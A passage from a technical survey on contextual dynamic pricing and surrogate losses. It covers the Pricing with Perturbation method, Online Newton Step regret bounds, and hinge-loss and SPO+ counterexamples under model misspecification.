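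*Optimal Semiparametric Dynamic Pricing with Feature Diversity* (Chai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) and *Minimax-Optimal Semiparametric Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Multimodal Revenue* (2026) solve related problems in which the noise distribution is unknown. But in both, the features only shift valuations up or down, so the scale is the same for every product.

*Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Heterogeneous Buyers* (Lykouris, Nietert and colleagues, 2025) studies buyers of K unknown types and proves regret of order K√(dT), up to logarithmic factors. Model A has a similar structure because its valuation can be written as x·(θ + Nη), so θ + Nη is the buyer's type. But with continuous noise the number of types is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee.

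Xu and Wang's lower bound gives part of the answer. They prove that worst-case regret in Model B is at least of order √(dT), using products that each have one feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Each product then has its own typical valuation and scale, so Models A and B are the same for these products, and the lower bound also applies to Model A.

An upper bound does not require the likelihood. In *Optimal Contextual Pricing under Agnostic Non-Lipschitz Demand* (Xu and Wang, 2026), the seller first charges random prices. Suppose valuations lie between 0 and 20 and the seller draws each price uniformly from that range. A customer with a valuation of 12 then buys with probability 0.6. If the seller records 20 for a sale and 0 for a refusal, the average record is 12, the customer's valuation. An ordinary least-squares regression of these records on the features therefore estimates θ.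 The paper assumes the same scale for every product, but this step only requires the noise to average zero for each set of features, so it also works in Model A.

A similar calculation recovers the scale. If the seller records 40p for a sale at price p and 0 for a refusal, the average record is the square of the valuation, which is 144 for this customer. In Model A with mean-zero noise, the expected squared valuation is (x·θ)² + (x·η)² times the variance of N. This is linear in the squares and products of the features, so a second least-squares regression can estimate it and, like the first, has no false minima. Subtracting the square of the estimated typical valuation and dividing by the variance of N gives the squared scale.

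This suggests a simple method for contexts drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The seller charges random prices for n rounds, then charges the best price under the estimates. The first stage loses revenue proportional to n. Afterwards, the squared error in the price is of order 1/n, and so is the loss per round if revenue is smooth around its peak and the scales stay away from zero. The total loss over T rounds is of order n + T/n, which becomes order √T, up to logarithmic factors, when n = √T. For a million rounds, the seller would charge random prices in about 1,000 of them, ignoring constants.

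If the argument holds in full, Model A's non-convex likelihood does not force regret to grow faster than √T when contexts are random. How regret depends on the number of features, d, would still be unsettled, because the second regression has about d²/2 coefficients, which suggests regret of order d√T, while the lower bound is √(dT). The argument also fails when contexts arrive in an arbitrary order, because the products in the first n rounds may carry no information about later ones.

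## How does a convex surrogate loss yield a regret bound?

Model B's negative log-likelihood is convex, so a seller who uses the model can find the best fit. But this loss measures how well the model predicts sales, while the seller wants revenue. To get a regret bound, we have to show that a seller who loses much revenue must also predict sales badly. A method that limits the total prediction loss then limits regret too. In this section the model is correct, so the policy gap is zero.

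### When the seller knows the scale

The argument is simplest when the seller knows the distribution of the noise in valuations and has to learn only how the typical valuation depends on the features. Xu and Wang (2021) study this case in *Logarithmic Regret in Feature-based Dynamic Pricing*.

Suppose the noise is logistic with a scale of 1 and the typical valuation is 2. The best price is 2, at which half the customers buy and the seller earns an average of 1 per round. A seller who estimates the typical valuation as 2.5 charges 2.26 and earns 0.017 less per round. This seller also overestimates the chance of a sale, and the expected log loss is 0.031 higher than under the true parameters. If the estimate is 2.25 instead, the revenue loss falls to 0.004 and the excess log loss to 0.008.

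Halving the error cuts both the revenue loss (the regret) and the excess log loss to about a quarter. As in the earlier pricing examples, the regret is at most a constant times the squared error. The expected log loss is curved around the truth, so its excess is at least another constant times the squared error. The regret is therefore at most a constant times the excess log loss, so the log loss is a valid surrogate.

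The seller therefore faces an ordinary prediction problem with a convex loss and can keep the total excess to order d log T. Xu and Wang prove that regret is also of order d log T, even if an opponent chooses the features in each round. No method can achieve a better rate.

### One price cannot identify two parameters

This argument fails if the seller must also learn the scale. In Model B the chance of a sale at price p is S(pβ − u), where u = x·θ and β = x·η. In the example, u is 2 and β is 1. Customers with u = 1 and β = 0.5 have the same typical valuation of 2 but a scale of 2. At a price of 2, half the customers buy in both cases, but the best price in the second case is about 3.13.

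Let a be the seller's error in u and b its error in β. The number inside S is then off by pb − a, and the excess log loss is at least a constant times (a − pb)². We can write this square as

(a − pb)² = a² − 2p·ab + p²b²

The coefficients form a two-by-two matrix with rows (1, −p) and (−p, p²). Its determinant is p² − p² = 0, so the square is zero for some nonzero errors, namely those with a = pb. At a price of 2, for example, a = −1 and b = −0.5 make the square zero.

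Suppose the seller instead charges p + δ or p − δ with equal probability. The average of the square is now

(a − pb)² + δ²b²

The matrix has rows (1, −p) and (−p, p² + δ²), and its determinant is δ². The average is zero only if both errors are zero. In the example with δ = 0.2, the seller charges 1.80 or 2.20. If the scale is 1, about 55 per cent of customers buy at the lower price and 45 per cent at the higher one. If the scale is 2, the figures are 52.5 and 47.5 per cent.

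The average is at least δ²/(1 + p² + δ²) times a² + b², so errors are hard to detect when the shifts are small. At a price of 2 with δ = 0.2, the multiplier is about 0.008. Xu and Wang use δ²/10, which is correct only for prices up to about 3. Their model limits prices to a fixed range, so replacing 1/10 with a smaller constant fixes the proof and keeps the multiplier of order δ².

Shifting the price also reduces average revenue, in the example by 0.01 per round for a shift of 0.2 and by 0.0025 for a shift of 0.1. The lost revenue is therefore proportional to δ², as is the information the shift provides.

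### Pricing with Perturbation

Xu and Wang turn this idea into a method called Pricing with Perturbation (PwP). In each round, the seller:

1. uses its current estimates of θ and η to calculate u and β for the product on offer
2. finds the greedy price, which would maximise expected revenue if the estimates were right
3. tosses a fair coin and adds δ to the greedy price or subtracts δ from it
4. charges this price and observes whether the customer buys
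5. updates the estimates with one Online Newton Step on the negative log-likelihood of that outcome.

The Online Newton Step differs from gradient descent in how far it moves. Let ∇ₜ be the gradient in round t, a list of the slopes of the loss with respect to all 2d parameters. The method keeps a matrix Aₜ and updates it and the estimates as follows:

Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ + ∇ₜ∇ₜᵀ

new estimates = old estimates − (1/γ)Aₜ⁻¹∇ₜ

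where γ is a fixed constant. The matrix accumulates information about each direction in which the parameters can change. The estimates move far in directions where past gradients were small and only a little where they were large. With a single parameter and gradients of about the same size in every round, the steps shrink in proportion to 1/t. Gradient descent with steps proportional to 1/√t would keep moving much more.

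If the new estimates fall outside the allowed set, the method moves them to the nearest allowed point. It measures distance with the matrix Aₜ, so that changes in well-measured directions count for more. *A Simple, Optimal and Efficient Algorithm for Online Exp-Concave Optimization* (2025) calls this a Mahalanobis projection. Apart from the projection, an update takes on the order of d² operations, and the seller never has to refit the model to all the past data.

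### Why the Online Newton Step learns quickly

The method needs a loss that is exp-concave, which is a stronger condition than convexity. It requires the loss to be steep only where it is also curved. For a loss ℓ that depends on a single number w, the condition is

ℓ″(w) ≥ α·ℓ′(w)²

for some α above zero. In Model B, w = pβ − u is linear in the parameters. The condition therefore carries over to all 2d parameters together, because the slope and the curvature point in the same direction. *Logarithmic Regret for Online Gradient Descent Beyond Strong Convexity* (2018) gives the general rule that a strongly curved function of a linear combination of parameters is exp-concave. The curvature in other directions can be zero, which is why a single price can give an exp-concave loss and still fail to identify both u and β.

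For exp-concave losses, the Online Newton Step has regret of order d log T against the best fixed parameters, whatever the sequence of outcomes. The aggregating algorithm achieved the same rate by mixing models. *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning* (2018) explains the connection by showing that exponential weighting leads to the Online Newton Step if the learner spreads normally distributed weights over all parameters and replaces each loss with a quadratic approximation.

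Unlike the aggregating algorithm, PwP uses one set of parameters in each round, so its bound has a factor of order 1/α. With logistic noise and w between −3 and 3, α is about 0.05, and it shrinks exponentially as the range widens, like the curvature in the earlier logistic regression example. Xu and Wang found a similar problem when the seller knows the scale. With normal noise, the constant in their bound grows exponentially as the noise shrinks relative to the range of valuations, so less noise can weaken the guarantee.

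### The chain of inequalities

To bound the regret of PwP, let aₜ and bₜ be the errors in u and β in round t, and let C₁, C₂ and C₃ be constants that do not depend on d or T.

The loss of revenue is at most a constant times the squared distance from the best price. This distance has two sources, the shift δ and the errors in the estimates. The greedy price changes smoothly with u and β as long as β stays above a fixed positive minimum. Summing over all rounds gives

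regret ≤ C₁ Σ(aₜ² + bₜ²) + C₁δ²T

*Minimax-Optimal Semiparametric Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Multimodal Revenue* shows that without this quadratic relation, when revenue can have several peaks, a small estimation error can make the wrong peak look best. The seller therefore has to keep comparing candidate prices across the whole range. Model B avoids this because its assumptions about the noise guarantee that revenue has a single peak.

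Next comes the surrogate regret, which is the expected total log loss of the seller's estimates minus that of the true parameters. The random shift ensures that the expected excess in each round is at least a constant times δ²(aₜ² + bₜ²). Therefore

Σ(aₜ² + bₜ²) ≤ C₂ × surrogate regret / δ²

Finally, the Online Newton Step limits the surrogate regret. Its guarantee compares the seller with the parameters that fit best in hindsight, and these fit the observed outcomes at least as well as the true ones. So

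surrogate regret ≤ C₃ d log T

Putting the three together, and absorbing the constants, gives a regret of order

d log T/δ² + δ²T

A larger shift reduces the first term and increases the second. The terms are equal when δ = (d log T/T)^(1/4), and each then equals √(dT log T). The table shows the trade-off for a million rounds and two features, with all constants set to 1.

| Shift (δ) | Bound on loss from estimation errors | Bound on loss from shifts | Total |
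|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 27,631,000 | 1 | 27,631,001 |
| 0.01 | 276,310 | 100 | 276,410 |
| 0.03 | 30,700 | 900 | 31,600 |
| 0.0725 | 5,260 | 5,260 | 10,520 |
| 0.1 | 2,760 | 10,000 | 12,760 |

The first row uses δ = 1/√T, which Xu and Wang recommend in an appendix. That choice conflicts with their theorem, which uses the fourth root, and it makes the bound useless because the total exceeds T. For short runs, the theorem also caps δ at a tenth so that the seller's price stays close to the greedy price.

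The formula for δ requires the seller to know T. A seller who doesn't can run PwP in periods that double in length (1, 2, 4, 8, ... rounds), restarting it with a smaller shift each time. The regret bounds for the periods form a geometric series, so restarting multiplies the total bound by at most about 3.4.

The fast rate of the Online Newton Step matters here because gradient descent guarantees only a surrogate regret of order √T. Dividing that by δ² would give a total of order √T/δ² + δ²T. With the best δ, the bound would be of order T^(3/4), which is about 31,600 for a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √T.

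### The step that needs a correct model

The second inequality depends on the expected gradient of the log loss being zero at the true parameters, for every product and every price. Any departure from those parameters therefore changes the expected loss only through the curvature, which always increases it.

With logistic noise, the expected slope of the loss with respect to w is the true chance of a sale minus the predicted chance. If the model is correct, these are equal at the true parameters and the slope is zero. Suppose instead that the model is wrong and its best available parameters predict a 45 per cent chance of a sale when the true chance is 50 per cent. The slope is then 0.05. If the seller's estimate changes w by a small amount h, the expected loss changes by about

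0.05h + 0.124h²

This is negative for any h between about −0.4 and 0. In such a round, the seller's estimates differ from the best available ones but have a lower log loss. The excess log loss no longer bounds the errors, so the second inequality fails.

When the model is wrong, fitting its parameters to a large amount of data does not restore the guarantee. At the best fit, the slopes average zero across the data, but the proof requires the expected slope to be zero in each round. The guarantee for the Online Newton Step holds for any sequence of outcomes and does not assume a correct model.

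### Why regret cannot be much lower

When the scale is also unknown, the best possible growth rate of regret rises from log T to √T. Javanmard and Nazerzadeh (2016), in *Dynamic Pricing in High-dimensions*, explain this using an "uninformative price", an idea they take from Josef Broder and Paat Rusmevichientong. Demand at such a price is the same under all the parameters the seller is considering, and the price is the best one under one of those parameters. The price of 2 in the example has both properties if the seller knows that the typical valuation is 2 but doesn't know the scale. *Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (2023) uses the same idea for its lower bound.

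Suppose the seller has 10,000 rounds and the scale is either 1 or 0.9. If the scale is 0.9, the best price is about 1.90, and a seller who always charges 2 loses about 27 in revenue over all the rounds. The seller can find out which scale is right only by charging a price other than 2, which loses revenue if the scale is 1.

Charging 2.50 loses about 0.056 per round, and after about 1,400 rounds the difference in expected sales between the two scales is as large as one standard error. Charging 2.20 loses less than 0.01 per round, but the seller needs about 8,200 rounds to learn as much. The total loss is about 79 in both cases. It hardly depends on the price because the loss and the information gained per round both grow with the squared distance from 2.

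With a million rounds, the hard case is a smaller difference in scale, about 0.03 instead of 0.1. Ignoring this difference adds about 270 to the regret, and detecting it adds about 790. Both amounts have grown tenfold while T has grown a hundredfold, which is √T growth. Xu and Wang prove the result for normal noise with scales of 1 and 1 − T^(−1/4). The constant in their bound is 1/24,000, so the bound establishes the growth rate but is little help in estimating the size of the loss in practice.

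The √(dT) lower bound for Model B combines d such problems, one for each product. Each product appears in about T/d rounds and contributes regret of order √(T/d). The proof requires T to be at least 2d²(1 + log d), or about 660 rounds for ten features, so that every product appears often enough. PwP's upper bound is larger by only a factor of √(log T). Lykouris and colleagues also prove that their √(dT) rate for a finite number of buyer types is optimal in d and T, up to logarithmic factors.

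### Simulations with the correct model

Xu and Wang compared PwP with RMLP-2, which Javanmard and Nazerzadeh designed for sellers who don't know the scale of the noise. RMLP-2 divides the rounds into episodes of length 1, 2, 3 and so on. It charges a random price in the first round of each episode and the greedy price in the others. It fits the model by maximum likelihood, using only the rounds with random prices. About √(2T) of the T rounds have random prices, which is enough for regret of order √T if the contexts are independent draws that vary in every direction.

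The original RMLP-2 assumes one scale for all products. For their main experiments, Xu and Wang changed it to estimate both θ and η, as PwP does, though this version has no proven guarantee. Both methods then used the correct model and the same convex loss. Each experiment had two features, normal noise, 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rounds and 20 runs. The table gives the slopes of lines fitted to regret on log-log axes and includes a separate experiment with the original RMLP-2.

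| Experiment | PwP | RMLP-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model, random contexts | 0.557 | 0.552 |
| Correct model, adversarial contexts | 0.513 | 0.959 |
| RMLP-2 ignores differences in scale | 0.536 | 0.681 |

With random contexts, regret grew at about T^0.56 for both methods. This is consistent with the theory, because √(T log T) also grows at an average rate of about T^0.56 between 512 and 65,536 rounds, the range of the plot. The near-identical growth rates suggest that updating after every round does not make PwP's regret grow more slowly when contexts are random and the likelihood is convex.

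In the adversarial experiment, the researchers chose the contexts to exploit RMLP-2's fixed schedule. The feature vector was (1, 0) in the rounds scheduled for random prices and (0, 1) in all the others. RMLP-2 therefore collected data on one product in about 360 rounds and priced a different product in the remaining 65,000 or so. It never learned the second product's parameters, so it lost revenue at a constant rate.

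RMLP-2 incurred this linear regret because it explored in the wrong rounds and did not use the data from the others. The model was correct, so misspecification played no part, and the policy gap was zero and the likelihood convex. PwP shifts the price in every round and learns from every sale or refusal, so it learns and earns in the same rounds whatever the contexts are. If RMLP-2 randomized which rounds get random prices, it would be harder to exploit, but as Xu and Wang note, it would still need contexts that vary in every direction.

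A similar failure occurred in the 2021 paper, where the seller knew the scale and did not need random prices. One of the paper's two methods, EMLP, makes each period twice as long as the last and fits the model by maximum likelihood at the end of each one. Xu and Wang tested it with two products that alternated between periods, so EMLP fitted its model to one product and then used it to price the other. Its regret grew with a slope of 0.912, although the model was again correct and the loss convex. A method that used the Online Newton Step on the same contexts had roughly logarithmic regret.

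The last row of the table does involve a wrong model. The original RMLP-2 ignored differences in scale between products, and its regret grew with a slope of 0.681 over 16,384 rounds, averaged over ten runs. PwP, which modelled those differences, had a slope of 0.536. The two methods performed alike on random contexts when both estimated the varying scale, so ignoring it is the most likely reason for RMLP-2's steeper slope.

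If the single-scale model has a policy gap, its slope of 0.681 would eventually rise towards 1. In that case, by the earlier formula for local slopes, the linear term would already make up roughly 36 per cent of total regret.

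## When does a surrogate guarantee survive a wrong model, and when does it fail?

PwP's regret bound relies on a correct model. Other surrogate guarantees hold even if the model is wrong, but they are useful only if some model in the class has a low surrogate loss.

### Guarantees that do not need a correct model

In classification, the learner predicts the sign of a score z and then sees the correct label y, either +1 or −1. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yz), is another common surrogate for the number of mistakes, besides the logistic loss. It is zero if the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1, and it rises linearly as yz falls below 1.

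The hinge loss is at least 1 whenever the prediction is wrong, so the number of mistakes can't exceed the learner's total hinge loss. The loss is also convex, so online gradient descent can keep this total within order √T of the lowest total for any fixed model in the class. Therefore

mistakes ≤ hinge loss of the best model in the class + a term of order √T

where the best model is the one with the lowest hinge loss. Neither step assumes that the model is right. But if even the best model's hinge loss grows in proportion to T, the bound allows the number of mistakes to grow just as fast.

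### A rare case that reverses every prediction

Suppose each round has one feature x and the score is wx, so the learner chooses only the weight w. In 90 per cent of rounds x is 1 and the correct label is +1. In the other 10 per cent x is 20 and the correct label is −1. Any positive weight predicts +1 every time and is wrong in 10 per cent of rounds, while any negative weight is wrong in 90 per cent.

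| Weight | Hinge loss at x = 1 | Hinge loss at x = 20 | Average hinge loss | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 1.05 | 0 | 0.945 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.2 | 1.011 | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 21 | 2.1 | 10% |

The average hinge loss is lowest at w = −0.05. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner with this weight makes about 9,000 mistakes, compared with 1,000 for the best proper policy. The guarantee still holds because it allows 9,450 mistakes plus the √T term, but a learner that guessed by tossing a coin would make only about 5,000.

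As in the earlier logistic regression example, one weight sets both scores. Raising w from 0 to 0.01 moves the score at x = 1 by 0.01 in the right direction and the score at x = 20 by 0.2 in the wrong direction. The average hinge loss rises even though x = 20 is rare.

Other convex losses fail in the same way. If a loss depends on yz and has negative slope −s at zero, the slope of the average loss at w = 0 is −s times the average of yx. That average is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so the slope is 1.1s. Because the average loss is convex and increasing at w = 0, its minimum is at a negative weight. With the logistic loss the minimum is at about −0.06, so logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood is also wrong 90 per cent of the time.

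Adding a constant feature solves the problem here. The score becomes wx + b, and w = −0.105 with b = 1.105 gives scores of about 1 and −1, so the hinge loss is zero in every round. The perceptron, which adjusts its weights after each mistake, then makes at most 494 mistakes, however many rounds there are. This limit is the squared length of the longest feature vector (401) times the squared length of the separating weights (about 1.23).

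### What convex losses can guarantee

*Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which adding a constant feature makes no difference. In one version, 45 per cent of cases are at x = 0.05 with label +1, 45 per cent are at −0.05 with label −1, 5 per cent are at 1 with label −1, and 5 per cent are at −1 with label +1. The average of yx is −0.055, so the best weight is again negative and the learner is wrong 90 per cent of the time. The best constant is zero because the data are symmetric around zero.

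The far cases can be even rarer if the common cases are moved closer to zero. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that, for any convex loss, the classifier that minimises it can misclassify almost every case even if some linear classifier is almost always right.

A positive result is possible if the good classifier is right by a clear margin. Suppose the features are scaled so that no feature vector is longer than 1, and a classifier with weights of length at most B gives a score with the right sign and a size of at least 1 on all but a share ν of cases. Its hinge loss is zero on those cases and at most B + 1 on the rest. The lowest average hinge loss is therefore at most (B + 1)ν, and so is the share of mistakes made by the classifier that minimises it.

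In the counterexample, dividing the feature by 20 gives B = 20 and ν = 0.1. The bound is then 2.1, which is useless because a share of mistakes can't exceed 1. If fewer than one case in 21 had x = 20, the average of yx would be positive and minimising the hinge loss would give the right sign. This matches the general threshold of ν = 1/(B + 1), above which any convex loss can fail completely.

No convex loss improves on the hinge loss's worst case by more than a factor of two. The logistic loss has a similar worst case to the hinge loss when B is large. Losses that penalize large errors more heavily have worse guarantees. Their error can grow as B² for the squared hinge loss and exponentially in B for the exponential loss.

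Minimizing the number of mistakes directly would avoid the problem, and with one weight the learner could just try both signs. With many features, finding the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it for all data unless P = NP. An improper learner can do slightly better than a convex surrogate. Ben-David and colleagues cite an efficient algorithm by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio that improves the bound by a factor of about log B.

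### Random labels and calibrated losses

Surrogate loss can be high even when the model is right. Suppose the class contains the best possible rule, but each label is random and has a 10 per cent chance of differing from the rule's prediction. The rule's hinge loss then averages at least 0.2, so the guarantee above would allow twice as many mistakes as the rule makes.

A better comparison is between excess losses. Suppose +1 is the correct label with probability p, which is above one half. The best score is 1, which gives an expected hinge loss of 2(1 − p). Any score of zero or less has an expected hinge loss of at least 1, so it exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least 2p − 1. The extra chance of a mistake from predicting −1 is also p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Excess mistakes therefore never exceed excess hinge loss, and on average

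excess mistakes per round ≤ (lowest hinge loss in the class − lowest hinge loss of any rule) + a learning term

The bracketed difference is zero if the class contains a rule that minimises the hinge loss. In the counterexample it is 0.945, and adding the constant feature reduces it to zero. More generally, adding features can restore the guarantee if it makes the difference small enough.

Statisticians call a surrogate classification-calibrated if minimising it over all possible rules also minimises mistakes. A convex loss has this property exactly when it has a negative slope at zero. The hinge and logistic losses both qualify, but they fail in the counterexample because the learner minimises them over a class with one weight. Ben-David and colleagues point out that calibration is relevant only if the class contains the best rule, or grows rich enough to approach it.

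### Reducing the learning term

Other research improves the second term of the original guarantee. Here, surrogate regret means the number of mistakes minus the total surrogate loss of the best fixed model, whereas for PwP both quantities were log losses. *Online Structured Prediction with Fenchel-Young Losses and Improved Surrogate Regret* (Sakaue, Bao and colleagues, 2024) builds on Gaptron, an algorithm that Dirk van der Hoeven introduced in 2020. With K labels and full feedback, Gaptron has surrogate regret of at most order K‖U‖², where ‖U‖ is the length of the best model's weights, and this bound does not depend on T.

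The method uses the difference between the surrogate loss and the chance of a mistake. At a score of zero, for example, the hinge loss is 1, but a learner that picks one of two labels at random is wrong only half the time. If Lₜ is the learner's surrogate loss in round t, the learner can keep its chance of a mistake below (1 − α)Lₜ, for some α between 0 and 1, by randomising when it is unsure.

The proof also needs the loss to flatten out near zero, so that its squared slope is at most 2M·Lₜ for some constant M. If S is the total surrogate loss of the best fixed model and D is the diameter of the set of allowed weights, gradient descent with step size α/M satisfies

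ΣLₜ ≤ S + MD²/(2α) + αΣLₜ

The last term is the usual addition to the bound from taking steps, and here it is at most α times the learner's total loss. Moving it to the left side gives (1 − α)ΣLₜ ≤ S + MD²/(2α). The left side is at least the expected number of mistakes, so surrogate regret is at most MD²/(2α), however long the learner runs.

Sakaue and colleagues extend the method to structured prediction, where the output might be a ranking, a matching or a tree. They use Fenchel–Young losses, which are built from a penalty on outputs. The loss is how far the correct output's score minus penalty falls below the highest possible value. It is never negative and is convex in the scores. A penalty based on entropy gives the logistic loss.

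Low surrogate regret can be misleading because scaling up the surrogate loss raises the benchmark. For the standard logistic loss, Sakaue and colleagues prove a surrogate regret bound of order ‖U‖², which is lower than Gaptron's by a factor of K. They also show that no method can do much better.

These results don't guarantee the learner few mistakes in the counterexample, because S still grows linearly. With the logistic loss in base 2, which is at least 1 for every mistake, the best weight has an average loss of about 0.98. With two labels α is 1/2, so a learner that kept this weight and randomised its predictions would be wrong in at most 49 per cent of rounds, compared with 90 per cent without randomising and 10 per cent for the best proper policy.

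### When the correct labels change over time

A class of fixed models can also be wrong because the correct label for the same input changes over time. Suppose x is always 1, and the correct label is +1 for the first half of the rounds and −1 for the second. Every fixed weight has an average hinge loss of at least 1, so a finite surrogate regret still allows a mistake in every round.

Sakaue, Bao and Cao (2025), in *Non-Stationary Online Structured Prediction with Surrogate Losses*, compare the learner with a sequence of models instead. Let F be the total surrogate loss of the sequence and P its path length, the total distance that its weights move. Under the same conditions on the loss, they prove that

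expected mistakes ≤ F + (MD/α)(D/2 + P)

A sequence of weights that switches once from 1 to −1 has zero hinge loss and a path length of 2, so with a suitably smoothed hinge loss, the learner makes only a bounded number of mistakes. The learner doesn't need the time of the label change as input, because the bound holds for every sequence.

In the original counterexample, the order of the cases now matters. If all the cases with x = 20 come at the end, one switch from 1 to −0.05 is enough. If they arrive at random, the sequence has to switch about 1,800 times in 10,000 rounds, so P grows linearly with the number of rounds and the bound is not useful. Sakaue, Bao and Cao prove that the dependence on F and P is tight.

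In experiments, a step size that depends on the difference between the surrogate loss and the expected number of mistakes did at least as well as two standard choices, and its advantage grew as the environment changed more.

### Limiting the cost of extreme cases

In the counterexample, a single case with x = 20 can have a hinge loss of 21, though it can cause only one mistake. The ramp loss avoids this by capping the hinge loss at 1. *Contextual bandits with surrogate losses* (Foster and Krishnamurthy, 2018) uses the ramp loss to prove a guarantee for contextual bandits.

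Their models give each of K actions a score, and the scores add up to zero. For a chosen margin m, the benchmark charges a model for the loss of every action whose score is not below −m. A good model must therefore clearly reject the bad actions. For a class with d parameters, they prove that some learner has an expected total loss of at most

benchmark loss of the best model + a term of order K√(dT log(KT/m))

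This holds for any sequence of contexts and losses, without assuming that the model is right.

This applies to the counterexample if we treat the two labels as actions with scores wx and −wx. With w = 1 and m = 0.5, the wrong label has a score of −1 when x is 1, so it adds nothing to the benchmark. When x is 20, the wrong label has a score of 20 and adds 1. The benchmark loss is therefore 0.1 per round, the same as the best proper policy's loss, so the learner can have sublinear regret against that policy.

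But the ramp loss isn't convex. In this example the average ramp loss is 0.1 for every weight above 0.5 and 0.9 for every weight below −0.025. The gradient is zero in both regions, so gradient descent that starts at −1 never moves. Foster and Krishnamurthy prove that a suitable learner exists but don't construct an efficient one.

They also give a polynomial-time algorithm, but it uses the hinge loss, so its benchmark is weaker. It chooses each action with probability proportional to the action's hinge value, max(0, 1 + score/m). With m = 1 and w = −0.05, it picks the wrong label 52.5 per cent of the time when x is 1 and never when x is 20. This makes it wrong in about 47 per cent of rounds, close to the result of randomising with full feedback.

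### Decisions based on predicted costs

Similar problems arise when a learner predicts costs and chooses the option with the lowest predicted cost. For example, a delivery company might predict the travel time on each road and take the route with the lowest total. The loss that matters is the difference between the chosen option's actual cost and the lowest possible cost. As with the number of mistakes, the learner can't use the slope of this decision loss to improve its predictions.

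SPO+, whose name comes from "Smart Predict, then Optimize", is a convex surrogate for the decision loss. When the learner chooses one option from a list, SPO+ is the largest value, over all options, of

(true extra cost) − 2 × (predicted extra cost)

where extra cost is relative to the option that is really cheapest. That option contributes zero, so SPO+ is never negative. If the learner picks an option that costs 3 more than the cheapest, its predicted extra cost is at most zero, so SPO+ is at least 3. The surrogate is therefore never below the decision loss.

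For two options whose costs differ by 1, SPO+ equals the hinge loss applied to twice the predicted cost difference. The hinge counterexample therefore also applies to SPO+ with a linear model.

SPO+ can fail even with a completely flexible model. Suppose option B costs 1 less than option A in 80 per cent of rounds and 10 more in the other 20 per cent, and no feature distinguishes the two kinds of round. B costs 1.2 more on average, so A is the better choice. But minimising average SPO+ makes the learner predict that B costs 0.5 less, so it chooses B. Least squares predicts the average difference, 1.2, and chooses A.

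The known conditions for consistency rule out such lopsided costs. Minimising expected SPO+ over all possible predictors gives the right decisions if the cost distribution is continuous, covers all values and is symmetric around its mean, and if the mean costs have a single best decision. Gupta and Huang (2024) note in *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients* that the existing regret bounds for SPO+ also require a well-specified class. When the class is well specified, least squares usually does better.

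### A counterexample with three options

*Addressing Misspecification in Contextual Optimization* (Bennouna, Amin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three options that cost 1, 2 and 2. The model class contains two predictions of these costs, (10, 1.1, 1) and (1, 3, 100). Only the second leads to the cheapest option, but least squares selects the first because it is closer to the true costs.

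The paper's claim that SPO+ is also lower for the first prediction is wrong. By the formula above, SPO+ is 19 for the first prediction and 0 for the second, so it correctly selects the second.

Different numbers do produce the failure. Let the true costs be 0, 1 and 10.

| Prediction | Chosen option | Decision loss | SPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5, 0.1) | First | 0 | 9.8 |
| (1, 0.9, 20) | Second | 1 | 1.2 |

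The first prediction leads to the right choice, but SPO+ penalises it for showing the third option as only slightly worse than the first. A learner that minimises SPO+ therefore selects the second prediction and loses 1 in every round, although the policy gap is zero. Least squares also selects the second prediction.

### Surrogates that target the best decision in the class

Bennouna and colleagues propose a surrogate that doesn't require a correct model. The user first sets a target β for the average true cost. The surrogate is the lowest predicted cost among all policies that meet this target, including policies outside the class, minus the predicted cost of the policy the model recommends. This difference is never negative, and it is zero if the recommended policy meets the target. Otherwise it is positive, provided that the model's predictions almost always have a single lowest-cost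 option.

In the three-option example, let β be 0, the lowest possible cost. The prediction (0, 5, 0.1) recommends the first option, which meets the target, so the surrogate is 0. The prediction (1, 0.9, 20) recommends the second option, but only the first option meets the target. The model predicts that the first option costs 0.1 more than the second, so the surrogate is 0.1.

In the hinge counterexample, suppose the target is mistakes in 10 per cent of rounds and the predicted difference in cost between the two labels is proportional to wx. The surrogate is then zero for any positive weight. For a negative weight −v, the recommended policy is wrong in 90 per cent of rounds, so meeting the target requires changing the label in 80 per cent of all rounds. The predicted cost of a change is smallest at x = 1, where it is v, so the surrogate is 0.8v. The surrogate is correctly lower for positive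 weights, but a learner could also bring it close to zero by shrinking the size of a negative weight, so the method has to keep the weights away from zero.

The surrogate isn't convex in general, but Bennouna and colleagues prove that for models that are linear in their parameters, every stationary point, where gradient descent can stop, is a global minimum. If the weights are not zero and β equals the lowest cost any model in the class can achieve, that minimum also gives the best proper policy. The learner doesn't know this cost in advance, so it has to try a range of values for β.

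Gupta and Huang derive their surrogate from the decision loss. Let V be the lowest total cost under a given set of predicted costs. If every predicted cost rises by a small number h times the corresponding true cost, V rises by about h times the true cost of the chosen decision. The surrogate estimates that true cost by dividing the change in V by h. With two labels, the surrogate is a ramp loss.

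As the amount of data grows and h shrinks, minimising this surrogate leads to the best policy in the class, even if the class is misspecified. The proof requires the predictions to have a smooth distribution, and it can fail if the predictions are all the same. In the paper's simulation with a wrong model, excess regret approached zero only for the paper's surrogates, and not for SPO+ or a Fenchel–Young loss.

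Neither method can be efficient on every dataset unless P = NP, since choosing the best linear classifier is a special case of the problem. Gupta and Huang acknowledge that minimising their surrogate is NP-hard in the worst case. The theorem by Bennouna and colleagues describes where gradient descent can stop, but not how many steps it takes to reach a useful solution.

### Experiments with missing features

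Bennouna and colleagues compared their method with SPO+ and least squares on simulated problems with 20 costs. The true costs depended on 31 features, each the product of a different combination of five variables. They removed 0, 20, 25 or 27 of these features from the model and ran 96 trials at each setting, with 20 training cases per trial.

With all 31 features, least squares had the lowest decision loss. As more features were removed, the paper's own method increasingly outperformed both alternatives. The results appear only as box plots, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

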